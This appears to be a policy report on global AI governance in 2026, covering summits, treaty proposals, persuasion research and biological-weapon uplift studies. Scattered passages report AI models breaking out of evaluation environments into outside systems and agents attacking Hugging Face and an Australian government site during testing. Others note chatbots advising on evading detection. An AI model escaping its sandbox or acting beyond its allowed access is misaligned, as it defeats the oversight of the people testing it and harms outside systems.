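For biological and chemical threats, the administration relies mainly on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a promise that Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again,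 and a board committee oversees the whole process. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness.

### Lewis's three conditions for an agreement

Some people who doubt global rules have no objection to them in principle and simply think that governments won't agree. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, sets three conditions for an agreement on AI:

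- **A shared sense of threat.** The Cuban missile crisis led to a generation of arms agreements because American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War and feared a nuclear one.
- **Agreement that the threat needs a joint response.** Governments can worry about the same danger and still prefer to deal with it separately.
- **Few participants.** Each additional party makes agreement harder.

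Lewis thinks present conditions fall short on all three. AI has had no crisis comparable to the Cuban missile crisis, and he considers biological weapons so hard to use that AI changes less than people fear. China has expressed concern about AI as a weapon but seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development, and he finds Russia's thinking unclear. On numbers, he rules out starting at the UN because its membership is too diffuse. He expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want seats in any talks between Washington and Beijing, and he would not let company leaders take part as equals of states.

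He also suspects that China might negotiate to slow the United States down. He recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China deliberately proposed thresholds that covered American arms but not its own. A negotiator could do the same with AI, for example by choosing a limit on computing power that only American companies had reached.

Trump's speech three weeks later supported Lewis on the first condition, since the president of the leading AI power was mocking the threat in public. The other two conditions don't really favour purely national action. A preference for few participants supports talks between two or three governments, and Lewis says that any agreement without China has limited value. He also asks what governments should add to existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention, a more modest project than writing a new treaty.

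A more serious problem with waiting for a shared sense of threat is that it may take a disaster to create one. Governments gained theirs from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended without a nuclear war. If the equivalent for AI is an engineered epidemic, countries will agree to act too late to save the people who die in it.

### Where national defences protect a country and where they don't

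The main objection to national action is that a country's rules don't stop harm that starts somewhere else. This is the weakest-link problem again. In reply to the White House's request, a British government spokesperson said that the risks from AI "do not stop at national borders". Supporters of the national view answer that good defences work whatever the source of an attack, and that a government learns from domestic testing what to defend against. This answer is much stronger for some risks than for others.

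The case for each country acting alone is strongest for cyberattacks. Once a bank has repaired a flaw in its software, nobody can use that flaw against it, whichever country the attacker's model came from. Early access to a powerful model lets defenders find flaws before attackers have the same tool. The June order is sensibly designed for this purpose, provided that hospitals and small utilities install the repairs.

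Leaving each country to handle the risk itself also works fairly well for chemical weapons. A chemical agent does not multiply, so most of the harm stays near the place of release, where the national government controls the police, the emergency services and the sale of ingredients.

Biological weapons are much harder to keep out. American testing can make American models refuse dangerous requests, but it has no effect on a foreign open-weight model or a laboratory abroad. After a pathogen is released, a country can still limit the damage with vaccines, protective equipment and early detection. These defences also help against natural epidemics, but they start late. Even the first covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about eleven months to get from a published genetic sequence to emergency approval. Early detection also depends on other governments reporting their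 outbreaks.

The case for each country acting alone is weakest for loss of control. U.S. rules still do a lot of good here, because they reach most of the companies that could cause the problem. But a review just before release may come too late. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems from evaluation environments, and OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents during testing. If a far more capable system escaped abroad, a country could protect its networks as it would against any hacker, but nobody has shown that this would be enough.

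National action therefore suits the United States better than it suits most of the countries Kratsios was addressing. President Macron wants every region to be able to audit the models it uses, and a government without AI companies of its own could at least refuse to buy an unsafe model. But it would still have no say over how a foreign company tests the next one. Mint reports that AI models targeted an Australian government website, among other systems, during testing, and no Australian law on buying or using AI would have prevented that.

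## The view that the agenda should cover more than extreme risks

Most countries, like Australia, have no say in how developers build the models their people use. Many of their governments reject Washington's answer, but they don't much like the short list of catastrophic risks either. They think it covers what worries the states and companies that already have AI, and leaves out the harm AI does now and the question of who gets to use it.

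### The case against starting with catastrophes

At the Geneva dialogue in July 2026, Guterres made the point about access by saying that penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most and that electricity is still arriving (Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). If AI can read a scan in a rural clinic within minutes, people die each year that clinics go without it. An engineered pandemic may never happen, while people die of late diagnoses every day. Negotiators who treat pandemic risk as urgent and put off access to AI in clinics are choosing to prevent possible future deaths before deaths that are already happening.

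Some harms from AI are also already happening. Guterres spoke of chatbots that had steered children towards self-harm, and of abuse images that anyone can easily make. The World Internet Conference group considers crime, false information and failures in critical systems the most pressing dangers, because all three have already done real damage. It thinks researchers still understand too little about what could trigger a catastrophe.

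The best argument for a wider agenda is that countries need the capacity to oversee AI even if they only want to prevent catastrophes. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research studio Digital Futures Lab, told the Geneva meeting that the lack of oversight capacity is one of the least-discussed AI divides, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. A government with nobody able to test a model can't tell whether the model crosses a red line, so it will weaken an agreement on red lines even if it signs sincerely.

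The claim that extreme risks are a rich country's worry is less convincing. Poor countries waited longest for covid-19 vaccines and would probably suffer most in an engineered pandemic. The consultations before Geneva, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, also complicate the picture. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. (In a survey like this, "safety" can mean protecting children as easily as preventing pandemics, so the ranking was hardly a vote for the short list.)

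### Who wants a wider agenda, and what they want in it

The version of this view backed by the most governments comes from the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often negotiates together with China. Uruguay's delegation, speaking for the bloc in Geneva, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for permanent, voluntarily funded support for universities, regulators and other institutions. It also wanted UN bodies to coordinate better and the dialogue to lead to practical projects. In the same speech, the delegation endorsed human oversight and safeguards against bias but did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. In New York in May, the Group of 77 had opposed standards that many countries "may lack the capacity to implement".

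Individual governments differed more than the joint speech suggests. Indonesia's minister called for "capacity before compliance" and rejected uniform rules, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Rwanda's minister complained that African companies struggle to expand when every market has different rules. Thailand's minister called fragmented governance the greatest risk to trust in AI and offered the country as a place to test common rules. Poorer countries can therefore disagree about whether they want more or fewer international rules.

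Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wants a wider agenda for a different reason, though he also takes catastrophic risks seriously. In February he described inequity, bias and discrimination as the biggest human rights risk from AI's rapid expansion (Sharma, *UN rights chief*, 2026). By 7 September he was telling the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and asking countries that host or supply AI companies to agree on red lines (Euronews, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*, 2026).

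A week later Türk wrote to governments and developers, asking them to work out rules for frontier models through multilateral forums. Arab News' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* quotes his letter as saying the rules should be "grounded in international human rights law". Mesazhi's *Shefi i OKB-së për të Drejtat e Njeriut thirrje për veprime*, an Albanian report, says he also listed harms already under way, including mass surveillance and disinformation campaigns. He wanted common safety standards, continuous human rights assessments and independent technical checks on systems that act on their own.

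Human rights and national sovereignty can conflict on a wider agenda. Civil society groups at Geneva asked for bans on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, in the same list as AI that worsens chemical and biological threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. China's police use facial recognition on a vast scale, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Other governments that want a wider agenda would also refuse it.

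China's official proposals combine safety and development. Four of the 15 points in the chair's statement from its July conference in Shanghai deal mainly with security (World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026)). They call for AI to remain under human control, for guardrails on frontier models, for clear limits on what AI agents may decide, and for crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale" against terrorists and criminal groups who misuse AI. The other points cover open-source software, energy, jobs, trade rules and cultural diversity.

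In these proposals, digital sovereignty means a country's right to choose AI products freely "without being coerced into taking sides", as Ambassador Jia Guide told the Geneva meeting (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”*, 2026). Governments that fear dependence on one supplier have good reason to like this definition. It also suits China, whose companies want to sell AI to countries the United States is courting.

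At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based there and help developing countries build and govern AI. Participants at a Brookings meeting noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and thought the organisation offered more show than commitment. DW counts ten African signatories, over a third of the members but less than a fifth of Africa's countries.

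Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva dialogue, but it produced no agreement to act. Afterwards, the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary of where views were converging. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas: AI's promise for development, the persistent divides in skills and computing power, human rights (especially children's), and the need for cooperation because nobody can govern AI alone. The list does not include weapons or loss of control. Delegates will meet again in New York on 3–4 May 2027.

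### Mass manipulation

Manipulation is on four of the six short lists compared earlier, and Guterres told the Geneva meeting that an AI-generated lie can now persuade as well as the truth. Researchers have tested a similar claim by having people talk with chatbots that try to change their minds.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models argued about political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when given instructions on how to argue. Tailoring the argument to the person and using a bigger model had smaller effects. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

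In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the effect during election campaigns. About two months before the 2024 American election, they had 2,306 people talk with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved about 10 points.

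These are large effects for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to have the conversation. If a real campaign got one in twenty of the other side's voters to talk with its chatbot, and each moved 3.9 points, the average shift across that side would be about 0.2 points. Getting people's attention may be harder than changing their minds, although a company whose assistant already talks with hundreds of millions of people wouldn't have that problem.

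The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A court can apply this wording within one legal system, but a treaty would have to work between governments that disagree about what speech is harmful. Chinese law restricts a good deal of political criticism, and the Trump administration calls many European rules on online speech censorship. If a treaty banned "manipulation" without settling this disagreement, a government could use the ban against its own critics.

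A duty to label AI-generated material would be much easier to agree on. China already has one, and the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act took effect in August 2026. But labels would probably do little against the kind of persuasion that Lin and colleagues measured, because their participants knew they were talking with an AI.

### Concentration of power

According to Xinhua, Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September that frontier AI poses three major threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. People use "concentration of power" for two rather different worries.

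Developing countries are mostly concerned that a few companies and countries own what everyone else needs, such as computing power. According to Brookings' summary of the UN scientific panel's report, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found the same shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, using a dataset of 500 systems. They also found that companies' share of the computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Their dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, so the true shares could differ somewhat.

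Others fear that a small group could use AI to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. If AI systems could do their work and obeyed one person, that check would disappear. The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about future systems. Figures on computing power don't test it, because they measure who could have power over others, not whether anyone will abuse it.

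| Test | Mass manipulation | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, hard to reverse | Uncertain; voters can change their minds again, but lost trust may not return | Potentially extreme if a ruler no longer needs anyone's cooperation |
| Crosses borders | Yes, through the internet | Yes for dependence on foreign suppliers; a coup mainly harms its own country unless that country is a great power |
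| National action fails | Partly; national law can reach platforms but often not foreign operators | Yes for countries without AI companies; much less so for the United States and China |
| Rivals share an interest | Weak; many governments run influence campaigns | Weak; the two leading states benefit from their position |
| Rule can be stated and checked | Labelling can; "manipulation" is much harder | Computing power is countable; "illegitimate" power is not |

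Both risks do worst on the fourth test. A rule against concentration would need the consent of the two governments that have about 90% of the computing power in those figures. They also disagree about what makes power legitimate, since one is an elected government and the other a one-party state.

Spreading control of AI to reduce concentration can make other risks worse. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the biggest risk is the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and recommended open-source tools to spread control. Open-weight models do this, but they also reach terrorists, and nobody can recall them. Strict licensing, by contrast, could leave the most capable systems with the few organisations that officials trust. Bengio's list includes both dangers, so anyone who adopts all of it has to decide how much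 of one to accept to reduce the other.

For now, national law looks like the better tool against a seizure of power. A parliament can forbid military AI systems that obey only one person, and judges can enforce competition law. The case for international attention is stronger for dependence on foreign suppliers, though more as a question of trade and development than as an emergency.

### Whether a wide agenda weakens the urgent part

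Supporters of a short list worry that negotiators with fifteen subjects will finish none of them. The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 seems to support this worry. It called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI with shared benefits, and 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed it. According to Dawn, it contained no concrete commitments to regulate the technology. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) mentions voluntary initiatives instead, such as pooling research capabilities.

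However, breadth can't fully explain why such agreements aren't binding. The Bletchley declaration of 2023 focused on frontier safety and had the support of only 28 countries and the EU, and it wasn't binding either. The more serious danger is that governments will use one subject as leverage over another. If a single deal covers both biological weapons and technology transfer, any government can delay the rule on weapons until it gets the technology.

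Agreeing on definitions also takes time. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026), a record of a meeting on AI diplomacy, lists the lack of shared definitions of "harm" among the major gaps. This is already a problem with four risks, and a wide agenda makes it much bigger.

Supporters of a wide agenda reply that most countries won't join unless they gain something, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a good precedent. Developing countries had little reason to give up cheap refrigerants when richer countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the parties to the protocol agreed on a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. China joined the following year and India the year after.

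### Access in return for safety duties

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) outlines both halves of a similar deal for AI. The first is a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories, thresholds for disclosure and minimum transparency. The second is wider access to computing power, data and skills. The guidance presents them as parallel parts of one roadmap, one for managing risks and the other for distributing rewards. A bargain would link them, so that countries took on safety duties as they received access. No government has proposed this exchange.

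More than 20 countries have already nominated centres to a UN-supported network for AI training and cooperation, and Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI to build skills, data and affordable computing power. UN bodies run 623 AI initiatives, but only 87 involve more than one body. According to CADE, civil society groups have asked for a "CERN for AI", a public computing facility that researchers in developing countries could use. Lack of money is the main obstacle. Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars last year, and that public spending on AI capacity in developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison.

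China and the United States already use access to win partners, but they don't ask for safety in return. China offers capacity-building through its new organisation and through open models. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that cooperates on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. Participants at the Brookings meeting said many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, after Washington held up the release of one.

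A safety bargain would also place the most important duties on American and Chinese developers, while the benefits would go mostly to countries that can't yet build a dangerous model. Those countries could still promise to report incidents, refuse untested systems and avoid becoming a haven for developers escaping stricter rules. These promises will matter more as training gets cheaper and more countries become able to cause harm.

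The kind of help countries receive also matters. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that renounce nuclear weapons gain access to peaceful nuclear technology, which can also be used to make weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A similar exchange for AI could go wrong in the same way, because computing power and model weights are also dual-use. Training people to test models is much safer, and a country needs people with those skills to keep its side of the deal.

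## The view that only binding limits on the most powerful AI would be enough

Teaching officials to test models achieves little if nobody has to act on a failed test. Some scientists and campaigners therefore want binding limits that would bar developers from training or releasing the most powerful models until an independent assessor accepted that they were safe.

### Why a ban on misuse may not be enough

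A developer who improves a model's reasoning, coding and planning usually makes it better at biology, hacking and deception too. The same advice can fix a failed vaccine experiment or a failed attempt to grow a pathogen. Looking for flaws in a bank's software is the same work whether it is done for the bank or for a thief. An agent that can work around obstacles for days is very useful, but that ability becomes harmful if the agent pursues the wrong goal.

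A list of banned uses doesn't limit this general ability and relies on people to obey it. Terrorists won't, and no treaty can deter an AI system that has escaped its operators. As models improve, more people become able to cause a disaster, so more people have to obey the ban every year. Negotiators can also ban only the dangers they have thought of. The Beijing red lines that limit a system's abilities avoid part of this problem.

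In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument about loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did little economic damage, but he thinks a more capable group that behaved no worse could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

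Another argument for acting early is legal. Common Dreams' opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that the law deals with most dangerous businesses through insurance, bonds and compensation funds, which all assume that money can make up for the harm. Money can't make up for a catastrophe, so the article concludes that only rules that apply beforehand would work.

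### What the proposals would require

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio asked for licences like those for medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) outlined a "conditional" treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, which would let developers keep building powerful models unless inspectors found the risk unacceptable. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, proposes sorting AI systems into tiers of risk and banning those in the highest tier.

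Two other documents propose prohibiting superintelligence, in the researchers' sense of AI far beyond human ability. One is a public statement of October 2025 organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank. The other is a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit.

| Proposal, from least to most strict | Trigger | Duty | Enforcer |
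|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's licences | Training or releasing frontier AI; no threshold given | Show independent experts that the system is safe, report incidents, carry liability insurance | Not named |
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | Training above a computing threshold | Accept audits; pause if the risk is unacceptable | AI security institutes judge, and governments enforce |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues' convention | The system's assessed level of risk | Get a licence, move the work to a joint international laboratory, or stop | Governments, overseen by new international bodies |
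| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Stop until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Not named |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Training above a computing cap, or research that leads towards superintelligence | Stop | A coalition led by the United States and China, which would track AI chips |

Bengio wants developers to demonstrate safety before training and again before release. The check before training matters because models have already done harm during testing. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants each country to require both checks by law. He would also make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from the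 market.

The conditional treaty would work in four steps:

1. AI security institutes would set the computing threshold and revise it as technology changed.
2. Companies that rent out computing power would identify their customers and report how much they used, so that governments could spot large training runs.
3. Public inspectors would test models during development, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and safety management.
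4. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make sure that the developer paused.

Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty needs the United States and China, and ideally would cover military models. Some of the earlier proposals they review are much stricter. A draft by Tolga Bilge would reserve training above $10^{23}$ computing operations for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it above $2.5 \times 10^{25}$. That upper limit is only two and a half times the $10^{25}$ threshold at which the European Union's extra duties begin, and several models already in public use exceed it.

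Nobody can yet prove that a powerful model is safe, which is a weakness of both the licences and the treaty. Britain's AI security institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe. Inspectors who insisted on proof would refuse every powerful model, turning licensing into a ban, but a licence might give little assurance of safety if they accepted whatever evidence developers had. The researcher Luca Righetti suggests designing tests that would clearly persuade policymakers of danger, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. A test that found such danger would give governments a firm reason to stop a model, but this approach puts the burden of proof on the inspectors, whereas Bengio wants it on the developers.

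The framework convention would set out shared principles and leave detailed duties to later agreements, called protocols. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine possible protocols, including ones on sharing benefits, concentration of power and manipulation, but propose negotiating the safety protocol early. This is a sensible answer to the disagreement over whether the agenda should be narrow or broad, because a dispute over one subject need not delay the others. A core group of countries could adopt the safety protocol first.

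The paper also suggests borrowing standards of acceptable risk from other industries. Nuclear plants typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Common Dreams. Even if that risk were spread equally over 50 years, it would be about 0.6% a year, nearly 60 times the nuclear limit. Severe core damage also doesn't necessarily hurt anyone outside the plant. Amodei's figure is a personal guess rather than an engineering estimate, but a regulator who believed it could hardly approve AI development under nuclear rules.

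A national version of the prohibition is before the US Congress. According to Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban AI systems that could exceed human cognitive abilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Companies that broke the ban could be shut down, and individual developers could face 20 years in prison. Unlike the bill, the October 2025 statement says when its ban could end, and it is much less clear about punishment.

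### Slowing down by choice

Company leaders began calling for a slowdown the same month. Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees have. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, their governments would seek wider coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), and Musk said Amodei was right. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also begun creating a standards body.

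In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants developers to take longer over safety but calls a stop or pause in training new models "infeasible and undesirable". He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and pace the most advanced development. At the end of November, he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

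The main difference between a voluntary slowdown and a treaty is who decides when to stop. Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Anthropic judges what is necessary, and it can change its mind. Under the conditional treaty, a public institute would make that judgment and a government would have to act. A promise also doesn't bind companies that haven't made it, and companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law.

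Large spending commitments make the promise harder to keep, because a company has to keep selling better models to pay for them. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. Bengio told the Security Council that the companies could already slow down but that "we shouldn't count on it". Their voluntary steps could still make a later treaty easier to enforce, because evaluators would already be working inside the laboratories.

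### Whether developers can remove the dangerous part

The case for limiting general capability depends on the claim that developers can't remove a model's dangerous abilities while keeping its useful ones. That claim seems partly true.

Separation looks fairly promising for biological weapons. Amodei argues that whether someone can use a model to build one depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tests them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block dangerous requests and reserve some knowledge for verified laboratories, and most users would never notice. But anyone who steals the model, or downloads an open-weight one, can remove those safeguards. A developer could instead leave dangerous biology out of the training data, although a model that reasons well may still be able to use a scientific paper that someone gives it.

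Harmful hacking is harder to separate from legitimate work because defenders need the same skills as attackers, so a safeguard strict enough to stop an attacker can also deny help to the victim. Clément Delangue told the Security Council that Hugging Face fought off OpenAI's agents with help from a Chinese model, which had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Indian Express.

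Bengio himself is trying to make AI more capable without losing control of it. He said in 2025 that harmful behaviour needs both capability and intention, and that because capability will keep growing, the problem can be controlled only through intention (Observer's *Yoshua Bengio Wants to Curb the Technology He Helped Usher In* (2025)). His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing a system trained to explain and predict but not to act. Canada and Germany awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026.

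If the project succeeds, a very capable system might make predictions without having goals of its own. However, a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some aim and having software carry out the answer. Accurate predictions about chemistry would also help someone who wanted to poison people.

The argument for a general cap is therefore weakest on biological weapons, which every short list of dangers includes, as long as the company keeps its model secure. Caps and prohibitions depend on the claim that no available safeguard would be good enough, but licensing does not. If safeguards determine whether a model is dangerous, somebody has to check that every developer has them, so Amodei's point about safeguards is a good reason to require licences.

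### Lost benefits, concentrated control and cheating

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. A one-year delay would mean 30 million more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million, the delay would have to lower the chance by more than 30 points. People who agree about the benefits of AI can therefore disagree about a pause because they have disasters of different sizes in mind.

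Supporters of limits reply that countries can restrict some AI systems and still benefit from others. Aguirre believes that controllable tools can still drive scientific discovery and cure diseases, and the framework convention would leave low-risk systems free of joint rules. This reply is convincing for specialised medical tools, but less so if the largest medical gains need the same general systems that the limits would hold back, as one would expect from the argument about inseparable abilities.

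Limits could also concentrate control. Licences favour companies that can afford lawyers and auditors, and a single international laboratory would give enormous power to whoever ran it. Bengio, who also fears concentrated power, replies that a small group in a handful of countries already makes the decisions, and that public oversight would spread control more widely. That is a fair answer for licensing, but a joint laboratory is harder to defend. Scholefield and colleagues would subject an international institute to the same audits as everyone else.

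The last objection is that limits would reward those who cheat. Amodei opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports keeping advanced chips from Chinese developers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

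Bengio argues that every country would lose a race to build superintelligence, because it would threaten them all. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a country that secretly builds one gains nothing from it. But a country that broke the limits could gain a large military or commercial lead well before reaching superintelligence. Supporters of the limits therefore rely on detecting large training runs, which need many chips and a lot of electricity.

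They also need a way to punish cheating. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that international treaties have, in the words of its title, "mostly failed to produce their intended effects", but have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement. Under one proposal in their review, certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This could put real pressure on a small exporter, but much less on the United States or China, which have large home markets and the most capacity to cheat.

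## How much AI helps someone make chemical or biological weapons

Governments will accept inspections and trade penalties only if they think the danger justifies them. Biological weapons are a good case to examine because every short list of such dangers includes them, and researchers have tested in real laboratories how much AI helps. Models now answer hard laboratory questions better than most specialists, but the largest laboratory trial gave no clear sign that AI helped beginners finish the work. That trial used models from mid-2025 and was too small to rule out that AI doubled the success rate.

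### Where AI could help

A would-be attacker has to get through several stages, and AI doesn't help equally with all of them.

| Stage | What the person needs | What AI may add |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A wish to cause mass harm | Little |
| Knowledge | An understanding of what to make and how | The most, because models collect and explain scattered research |
| Materials | Ingredients, equipment and somewhere to work | Advice on getting them, but not the things themselves |
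| Laboratory skill | The ability to do delicate work and find out why it failed | Disputed |
| Delivery | A way to reach many people | Some help with planning, which the laboratory trials did not test |

Experts who test chatbots for AI companies say the help already goes beyond textbook knowledge. They told The New York Times in April that several chatbots had also given advice on materials, delivery and avoiding detection, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said one chatbot had described steps he hadn't thought to ask about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

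AI can still help someone by giving them public information they would never have found or put together themselves. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, argues that typing one question is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. But the experts' reports are anecdotes with no comparison group. Relman can also tell a good answer from a bad one, which a beginner often can't.

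### What the models know

AI does best on written tests. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. Three dozen leading experts who took parts of the test in 2025 averaged 22%. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 one OpenAI model outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

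Beginners get much less out of the models than these scores suggest. In February 2026, researchers led by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, then at Scale AI, published a study of 57 beginners working on biology tests. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists the gain in accuracy from AI as 4.16-fold. But on SecureBio's test, beginners with AI scored only 28%, about half of what the latest models score alone. Some of that gap is because the study used older models. The rest probably comes from beginners not knowing what to ask or which answer to believe.

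A written test also describes the problem clearly, whereas someone in a laboratory first has to notice that something is wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, because many older tests rely on images picked for scientific papers. OpenAI reports progress between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra but also lists areas where its models still fall short. These tasks are closer to real work, though they still measure the model alone.

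### What happened when beginners tried the work

The newest laboratory evidence is a November 2026 re-examination of a trial from the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus.

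Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on smaller measures. On one basic task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

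Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, show that a lack of hands-on practice only partly explains why beginners failed. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at a task in which people had to choose components from a supplied list, which required only thinking, and then assemble them by hand.

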